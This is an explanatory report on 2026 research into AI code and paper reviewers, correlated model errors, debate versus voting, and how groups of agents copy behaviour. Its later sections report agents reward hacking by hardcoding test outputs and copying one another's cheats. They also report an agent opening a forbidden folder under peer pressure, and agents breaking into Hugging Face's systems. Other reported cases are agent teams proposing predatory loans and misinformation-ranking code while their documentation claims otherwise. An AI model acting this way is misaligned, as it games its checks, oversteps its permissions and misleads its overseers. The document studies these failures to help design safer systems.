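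That is a real improvement on 16.7%, but about one accepted patch in eleven is still faulty, even with the best of these reviewers. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, about a third of those Opus accepted would be wrong.

Opus would reject about 29 sound patches along with 55 wrong ones. So about a third of its rejections would be false alarms, even though it rejects only 6% of sound patches.

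### Other tests of code review

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports lower detection rates. It uses 174 pull requests to open-source Python projects, each of which introduced a defect that was later fixed. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged this product by whether its comments seemed sensible would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

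These results probably understate what current reviewers can do. Apart from the commercial product, the reviewers either read the changes once or then also criticised and revised their own reviews. Neither setup let the model run code or use other tools. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, is much older than the Claude 5.5 models. It did better on serious defects. When it revised its reviews, it found 46% of those rated high severity and 27% of those rated medium.

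A larger test with newer models had more encouraging results. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests, each with a bug that people had confirmed, from 98 public projects. Claude Opus 5, which could run code, identified the bug in one of its top five comments for 71.9% of the pull requests. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

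Opus 5 found 72% of bugs in Yang and colleagues' test, while the newer Opus 5.5 rejected only 55% of wrong patches in the other test. Part of the difference is that Yang and colleagues counted any comment that identified the bug, whether or not the reviewer would have blocked the change. By that standard, Opus 5.5 scored about 65%, on faults that had already got past one set of tests. Opus 5 also made about six comments on each pull request, and Yang and colleagues didn't count how many were false alarms.

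The models performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 further pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, and finding many of the others required knowledge of the project. This matters for companies that want to replace their human reviewers, since most of these companies work on private code.

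Across the strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 96% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56%, so failure to open the right file explains few of the missed bugs. Sometimes the agents trusted the code's author too much. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the author explained what the code was supposed to do in both the description and a code comment. The code didn't do it, and every model approved the faulty line.

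Neither Shen and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues had people review the same changes, so their results can't show whether a human would have done better. Yang and colleagues give a human detection rate of 50%, but only because they built the test from equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and bugs that people found later. Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that had escaped human review and missed 20% of those that humans had caught. Together, the humans and Opus 5 found 82% of all the bugs.

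### False alarms in daily use

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments that developers had replied to, all written by CodeRabbit, a popular review agent. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, while the rest led to discussion. They dismissed as invalid 35.8% of the functional defects that CodeRabbit reported.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 6% false alarm rate for Opus 5.5, which counts rejected patches rather than individual comments. They also leave out the roughly 90% of CodeRabbit's comments that got no reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a comment when they disagree with it. The data end in September 2025, and developers' acceptance of the comments had been rising.

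Better reviewers may not miss fewer faults if the agents they review also improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had the same three models judge patches from 35 versions of a coding agent. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. The same pattern appeared with eight versions of a second agent, probably because better agents make subtler mistakes. A company that upgrades its coding agent but keeps its old reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of faulty patches, although there would be fewer of them to catch.

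### Reviewing scientific papers

Reviewers can test code by running it, which they can't do with most other kinds of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can review other kinds of work by comparing human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. It has the best human baseline of any study discussed here because experts rated both kinds of review by the same criteria.

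The human reviews were the ones the journals had obtained before publication. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

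| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human reviewer, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three beat the worst human reviewer.

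The comparison may favour the AI reviewers slightly. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made almost nine on average. This limit could let the AI reviewers leave out their weaker points, although the researchers consider it a stricter test for the AI. The AI reviews also had a distinctive format, so the scientists could probably identify them.

The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for work that is tedious for people, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the code behind a paper. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of a formula the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

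The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist would know that researchers at CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, normally keep this material internal. The reviewer applied a generally sensible standard where it didn't belong, much as a code reviewer might demand a change outside the scope of the issue.

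Other criticisms were false. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a procedure for correcting it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame these errors on the models' limited ability to keep track of long papers with many files.

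The study can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows all the faults in the 82 papers. The closest substitute is a benchmark that the researchers built from 78 of the papers, which measures what share of the human reviewers' best criticisms an AI reviewer also makes. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.5 matched 38% of the human criticisms and the newer Opus 4.7 matched 39%. GPT-5.4 matched 27% with the same limit and 42% with a limit of 15.

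Human reviewers don't repeat each other much either. One human reviewer raised only about 26% of another's points, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human's points. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

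## Does a second reviewing agent add an independent check?

A second reviewing agent helps only with the faults that the first one misses. If the online shop's first reviewer overlooks the code that leaks invoices, the value of adding a second depends on how likely the second is to overlook the same code. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the chance that both reviewers miss a fault only if their mistakes are unrelated, and most of the evidence suggests that they are related.

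### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose two reviewers have miss rates m₁ and m₂. Let r be the correlation of their misses, which is 0 when a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a given fault is

m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

The term m₁m₂ is the chance that both reviewers miss an error if they are independent, and the rest is the extra risk from correlated errors. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

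The table applies the formula to two reviewers that each miss 45% of faults, as Opus 5.5 did in the Django test. The last column covers the earlier job with 20 essential parts, each 95% likely to be right before review. It assumes that the agents repair every fault a reviewer finds and that false alarms do no harm.

| Correlation of misses (r) | Both reviewers miss | Whole job is right |
|---|---|---|
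| 0 | 20% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 72% |
| 1 | 45% | 63% |

A second reviewer adds nothing when its misses are perfectly correlated with the first's (r = 1), but it adds a lot when they are uncorrelated (r = 0). Four uncorrelated reviewers would together miss only about 4% of faults, enough to get the whole job right 96% of the time.

A second reviewer that judges differently from the first catches more faults but also rejects more sound work. If either reviewer can reject a change, and each rejects 6% of sound work, together they reject almost 12% when their false alarms are independent and only 6% when they are identical.

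### Same weights and similar training

Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. If the model never learned a rule, both copies lack it, and a second run differs from the first only by chance. In the Django test, repeated reviews by Opus 5.5 caught nothing new.

A model from another company has different weights, but it may have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar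 errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a second reviewer less useful whatever their cause.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide a more recent value for r. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation of their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That multiple is high partly because errors were rare. For two reviewers with miss rates of 45%, r = 0.56 gives a joint miss rate of 34%, which is 1.7 times the rate for independent reviewers.

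The correlation was no lower between leading models from different companies (0.42) than among three Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open one it was only 0.07, which makes a weak second reviewer more useful than you would expect from its miss rate. By the formula, adding a reviewer that misses 70% of faults at r = 0.07 would bring the joint miss rate to 33%, about as low as adding a second strong reviewer at r = 0.56.

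The benefit may be hard to get in practice. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. All these correlations come from models judging which response is better, so they are only a rough guide to how often two reviewers miss the same bug.

### A shared conversation

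When an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation, it uses the same weights and can see its earlier reasoning. If that reasoning contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without outside feedback and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A company reviewing real work doesn't have those answers.

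That paper's title is too strong for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that, on average, revision improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles where the model could easily check whether its answer met all the conditions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 76% to 94%. On a harder set of reasoning questions, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3%.

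Results for open models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Zhang also gives a formula that helps to explain why good models gain less. If a is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

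(1 − a)R − aH.

A model that answers 95% of questions correctly gains 1.75 points if revision fixes 35% of its wrong answers. If revision also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, the model loses 1.9 points and ends up slightly less accurate than before. False alarms did similar harm in the 20-part job.

### A shared misreading of the request

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for "old invoices", and the lead agent takes this to mean invoices more than a year old. It writes that interpretation into the instructions for the sub-agent and every reviewer. The finished code hides last month's invoice, and all the reviewers approve it because it does what their instructions require. Using four models from four companies as reviewers would make no difference, because the mistake came from the text they all received. The easiest remedy is probably to give the reviewers the customer's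 own words.

Zietsman (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. A reviewer that sees only the code has no outside standard, so it "checks code against itself, not against intent". Using a different model makes the errors less correlated but doesn't supply that standard. Zietsman therefore wants developers to first write an executable specification, a set of examples of the required behaviour that software can run as tests, and to use AI review only for what such tests can't cover.

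Three small experiments support part of this. In the last, Zietsman planted a bug in each of five functions, and each bug broke a rule from a specialist field. Four reviewing tools built on models from three families reviewed each function five times without seeing the rules. In a function that handled medical codes, the bug broke the rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, and all four tools missed it in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap every time and described the wrong values as the official ones, while Gemini caught it every time.

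A different model helped with the fuel rule, which Gemini had evidently learned, but not with the medical rule, which none of the models applied. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but this is weak evidence for tests because the bugs were planted, the tests targeted them exactly, and a real specification would have gaps.

The argument is also too strong if it means that review without a specification is always circular. In the first experiment, Claude found five ordinary programming bugs in every run without a specification. It had learned from its training what such code should do, which gave it a kind of outside standard. The problem is most serious for requirements that appear in neither the training data nor the prompt, such as a shop's own refund policy. And if the lead agent writes the specification, it will get "old invoices" wrong there too.

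### Does a different model help?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean (ten each of pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song then ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

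The main result comes from comparing pairs of reviews. For each review, the reviewer started in a fresh session and saw only the artifact. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 artifacts.

| Artifacts | Pair of reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| All 30 | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
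| 29 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| 29 | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's lead of 14 points over two Claude reviews is statistically significant. Its lead of 4 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews isn't.

Replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review adds a reviewer with different blind spots, but it may also add a better reviewer, since the single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors and the single Claude review matched 56. Two GPT-5.4 reviews achieved most of the gain without mixing models. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it hadn't written the artifacts. To show that mixing models helps, the mixed pair would have to clearly beat both same-model pairs, and it clearly beat only one. A company with two Claude reviewers should probably replace one of them, but this experiment can't tell it whether to look for a different model or a stronger one.

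The counts also give an estimate of r for missed errors, which suits the formula better than the correlations between judges. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The difference gives r = 0.31. At that correlation, two reviewers that each miss 45% of errors would have a joint miss rate of 28%. Some of the correlation must come from errors that any reviewer would find hard to see.

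Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of matched errors by only 1.3 percentage points, to 58.0%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewing alone, did no better than Claude.

Reviewing in a fresh session didn't significantly improve Claude's score, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its comments that matched one. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation. Asking for another review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

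Song reports problems with the records behind these results. Before the analysis, Song excluded 44 sessions. Fourteen were failed calls, and the other 30 were a run of Claude reviewing in its original conversation. In that run, 92% of the comments also appeared inside the script that wrote the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The main comparison uses other Claude reviews, but those have no raw output to check either. Also, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, while the matching software compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. The software may therefore have missed errors that Claude found, which would make the mixed pair's lead look bigger than it was.

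### Favouritism or leniency?

Bias, as well as correlated errors, is a reason to distrust self-review. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models favour text they generated themselves, so a company might expect a Claude reviewer to be lenient with Claude's code.

Shared mistakes can produce the same pattern even when a model doesn't prefer its own style. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, and this overrated the less accurate models, especially those from the grading model's own company. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had given the same wrong answer.

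A reviewer's bias towards its own work also has to be compared with its general strictness. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer science papers, and each agent reviewed all of them with access to the code and logs. The table shows the average scores on a 0 to 10 scale.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers | All papers |
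|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.95 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.69 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that reviewers' general severity mattered more than any tendency to favour their own papers, and the last column supports this. Under their guidelines, a 6 meant "revise" and a 4 meant "reject", so Kimi Code would not have rejected Claude Code's average paper, but Codex would have rejected it by a wide margin. Kimi Code was the most lenient reviewer but gave its own papers its lowest scores.

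The table still hints at favouritism. Codex and Claude Code each ranked their own papers first, and Codex scored its own a point above Claude Code's, while Kimi Code scored Claude Code's half a point above Codex's. But the gap in Codex's scores may be justified. When the researchers themselves inspected the papers, they found results that didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers and 31% of Claude Code's.

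It is therefore more urgent for a company to check how often a reviewing agent rejects work of known quality than to make sure the agent comes from a different vendor. A lenient reviewer from another vendor could easily miss more errors than a strict one with the same weights as the agent that wrote the work.

### Debate and voting

A company can have several agents vote on an answer instead of giving each agent a separate review. It can also have them debate, which means they read one another's answers and reconsider their own over several rounds. Debate seems like it should work better than voting, because an agent with the right argument could persuade the rest.

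Most of the gain from debate between agents comes from the voting. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that a debate using nine responses got 83.0% of school mathematics problems right, while a vote over nine separate responses got 88.2%. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven benchmarks with groups of five small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a simple vote 76.9%.

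Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that debate alone shouldn't be expected to help. In their model, each agent gives answers in proportion to how strongly it believes them, and it believes an answer more strongly each time another agent gives it. On average, the answers an agent receives match what the group already believed, so the group's expected belief in the right answer doesn't change. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth by chance. The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, but debate is supposed to help by letting agents weigh those arguments.

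Real agents respond to arguments, but this doesn't seem to help them much. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that another agent's reasoning influenced a model more than that agent's answer alone. Yet when three copies of a small open model debated for three rounds, they improved on their initial vote by only about one point for two models, and by an uncertain half a point for a third. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

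On questions where three agents initially disagreed, their answers after twelve rounds of debate had the statistical weight of 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes. When the agents reconsidered alone instead, their answers had the weight of 1.70 to 2.10 votes. Agreement among three agents after a long debate is therefore roughly equivalent to one opinion.

These were models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies use for serious work. There is less evidence about stronger models. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports 93.8% for a five-round debate and 94.4% for a three-response vote on a test of general knowledge. Both scored 99.0% on school mathematics. These tests were too easy for the models to reveal any benefit debate might have.

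Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the voters share. By a standard formula, n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The models judged how two sentences relate, and the panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel.

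*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a company reviewing code can let any single objection stop a change and have a person settle the dispute. This makes use of the one reviewer that noticed the leak. But the person would see only the cases where the agents disagree. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

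## What happens when agents can see and copy one another's work?

Two agents can make the same error because they learned from the same text or because one read the other's work. Most multi-agent systems let agents read one another's work through a shared codebase, a message board or a log of past submissions, and much of the benefit of a team depends on it. So a company that has tested an agent alone and found that it follows the rules doesn't yet know whether ten copies will follow them together. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they often won't, although this depends heavily on the model.

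### A test that honest code can't pass

Suppose one of the online shop's tests mistakenly requires an invoice for three £10 items to total £31. Correct code fails this test, but a sub-agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 31 for exactly that invoice. This is reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test of this kind. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and analysis of each. The instructions always forbade agents to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

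Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. These agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only model in 14 of the 17 experiments.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were accepted and correct code was rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

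Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat did most of the damage in all three models of a later experiment:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

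The cheating also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new agent for each task may be a simple precaution.

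To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents, so part of that gap could come from some problems being easier to cheat on than others. The spread stopped by itself when the networks moved to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

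### Why didn't rejecting the cheat contain it?

In the experiments so far, a faulty automatic check approved the cheats. Vaid tested whether a competent reviewer would solve this by having an agent read each submission and decide whether to accept it. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, well below the 5% required for the job with 20 essential parts. A line of code that names a test's exact input is probably easier to spot than the subtle faults in the Django patches. Each of 172 workers then saw a cheat in the record, labelled "rejected" in nearly every case, and 59 of them still cheated.

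The reviewer and the workers ran the same model, which rejected cheating as a reviewer but later cheated in the same way as a worker. The workers' cheating therefore wasn't due to a failure to recognise it.

A reviewer controls what leaves the system, but not necessarily what the other agents read. The rejected code stayed in the record, where agents could still learn from it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives an agent both permission to cheat and a method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but an agent can still copy the method, which is useful if all its honest attempts fail the test.

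Another experiment partly separates the two. Vaid kept an accepted cheat in the record but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission clearly mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. The obvious next test is to delete rejected cheats from the record, which Vaid leaves for future research.

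The reviewer experiment had no comparison group of workers who saw no cheat. Its 34% cheating rate is far above the 7% for agents working alone, but close to the 33% for team agents in the first round, when there was nothing in the record. Some of the 59 might have cheated whatever they saw. The audit experiment is better evidence that agents still copy a cheat after somebody has condemned it.

Copying gives the reviewer more cheats to catch, so it does the most harm when the reviewer misses many of them. With a miss rate of 0.6%, probably none of the 59 new cheats would get through, but the shop would still lose time and money, and it wouldn't learn that its test was wrong. With the 45% miss rate of Opus 5.5 in the Django test, about 27 would get through.

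### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents can limit the spread of cheating by warning their teammates early. In one experiment without labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two.

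Warnings worked poorly once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. Placement also mattered, as a note in the record above the honest agent's code had almost no effect. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Vaid therefore recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see and so can't tailor their code to. Warnings should reach the team before the work is labeled accepted.

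### The exception and the limits

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With a teammate's accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. The result for Opus 5.5 is as important as the 94%, because it shows a model can read a record full of approved cheating and ignore it. Opus 5.5 understood the problem well enough to report it, so it wasn't merely unable to cheat.

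Claude models can copy cheats too, and sometimes do so more often than OpenAI's models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave their code to other models as examples. With ten examples from the model whose cheats were copied more often, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again with the error message, it cheated in up to 30% of cases.

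Hu and colleagues also derive the conditions under which a rare cheat spreads. Suppose each agent sees k submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of passing submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent who sees one cheat successfully copies it, and u the chance that an agent who sees none passes the tests honestly. Cheats will make up about kxθ/u of the next round's passing submissions, so each round multiplies their share by

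R = kθ/u.

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If k = 5 and θ = 0.1, it spreads among agents that can solve 40% of their tasks honestly (R = 1.25) but dies out among agents that can solve 80% (R = 0.63), because their more frequent honest successes displace the cheats.

Vaid's tasks are close to a worst case because honest code could never pass the tests. Real test suites also contain mistakes, but most real tasks have an honest solution. The findings are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

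A smaller experiment suggests the effect isn't confined to programming. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point, in which an agent on a finance team needed a file from a folder it wasn't allowed to open. Before each step, it read updates from ten scripted teammates. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammates reversed course, and in 98% when eight did. Direct arguments for breaking the rule instead reduced violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason, so a person reading its logs would have had trouble finding the cause.

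Nobody planted the first cheat in another case, which happened outside an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laurmaa quotes a message in which one agent acknowledged that this was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However, task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### When each agent does only its own part

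The agents in those experiments broke a rule in their instructions. A team can also do something its members would refuse to do alone, even when none of them decides to break a rule.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem that had led real companies into trouble with US regulators. In one of these, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans, and its most profitable customers were poor households that kept refinancing. The other two were software tasks, in which agents built a news recommendation system and a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

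Language models scored each consultancy proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics score was based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so it measures whether a model behaves as its developer says it should. For the two software tasks, the researchers ran the code instead of using a judge. They measured article views and the share of misinformation in the first task, and cost per patient and missed sepsis cases in the second. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

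The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than the single agents.

| Tasks | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

On the bank task, a single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a scheme to improve customers' finances instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and selling them loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also proposed paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

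Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a very high ethics score. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the single agents' lead on the seven-point ethics scale, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points without them. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated the single agents higher on ethics, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams. Only one crowdworker rated each of the 74 proposals, so these ratings are more a check on the scoring than an expert judgment.

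The word "effective" in the paper's title needs some care because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and the business score penalised proposals that swapped the client's problem for a more ethical one. The higher business scores and lower ethics scores therefore partly reflect the same result.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues propose two causes based on the transcripts. The first is that dividing a task can remove its constraints. An agent that only projects revenue or searches the web has no obvious reason to ask whether the loans are fair, whereas a single agent works on the whole problem.

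In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system minimised misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put articles with high misinformation scores first. Of the top 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent in the equivalent run. Anyone who checked only the documentation would have thought the team had followed its instructions.

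The second cause is that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers in this team tended to run the existing tests and approve the work if it passed.

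These explanations come from reading transcripts. The researchers didn't test them, for instance by repeating the ethical constraint in every sub-task. That test would be useful because repeating the constraint is also the easiest remedy.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both scored higher for ethics by the same amount, so the gap remained the same. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap, but only because its single agents also scored poorly for ethics.

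### Acting alike, trusting liars and ignoring the one who knows

Anthropic published experiments in August 2026 on how groups of agents behave when nobody tempts them to cheat. The experiments show three more ways a group can do worse than its members.

Agents that run the same model often make the same choice, even without copying. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents sharing a system that could run a limited number of jobs all tried to get in first by sending requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This behavior would be a nuisance from one agent, but it stops the system when a whole group does it.

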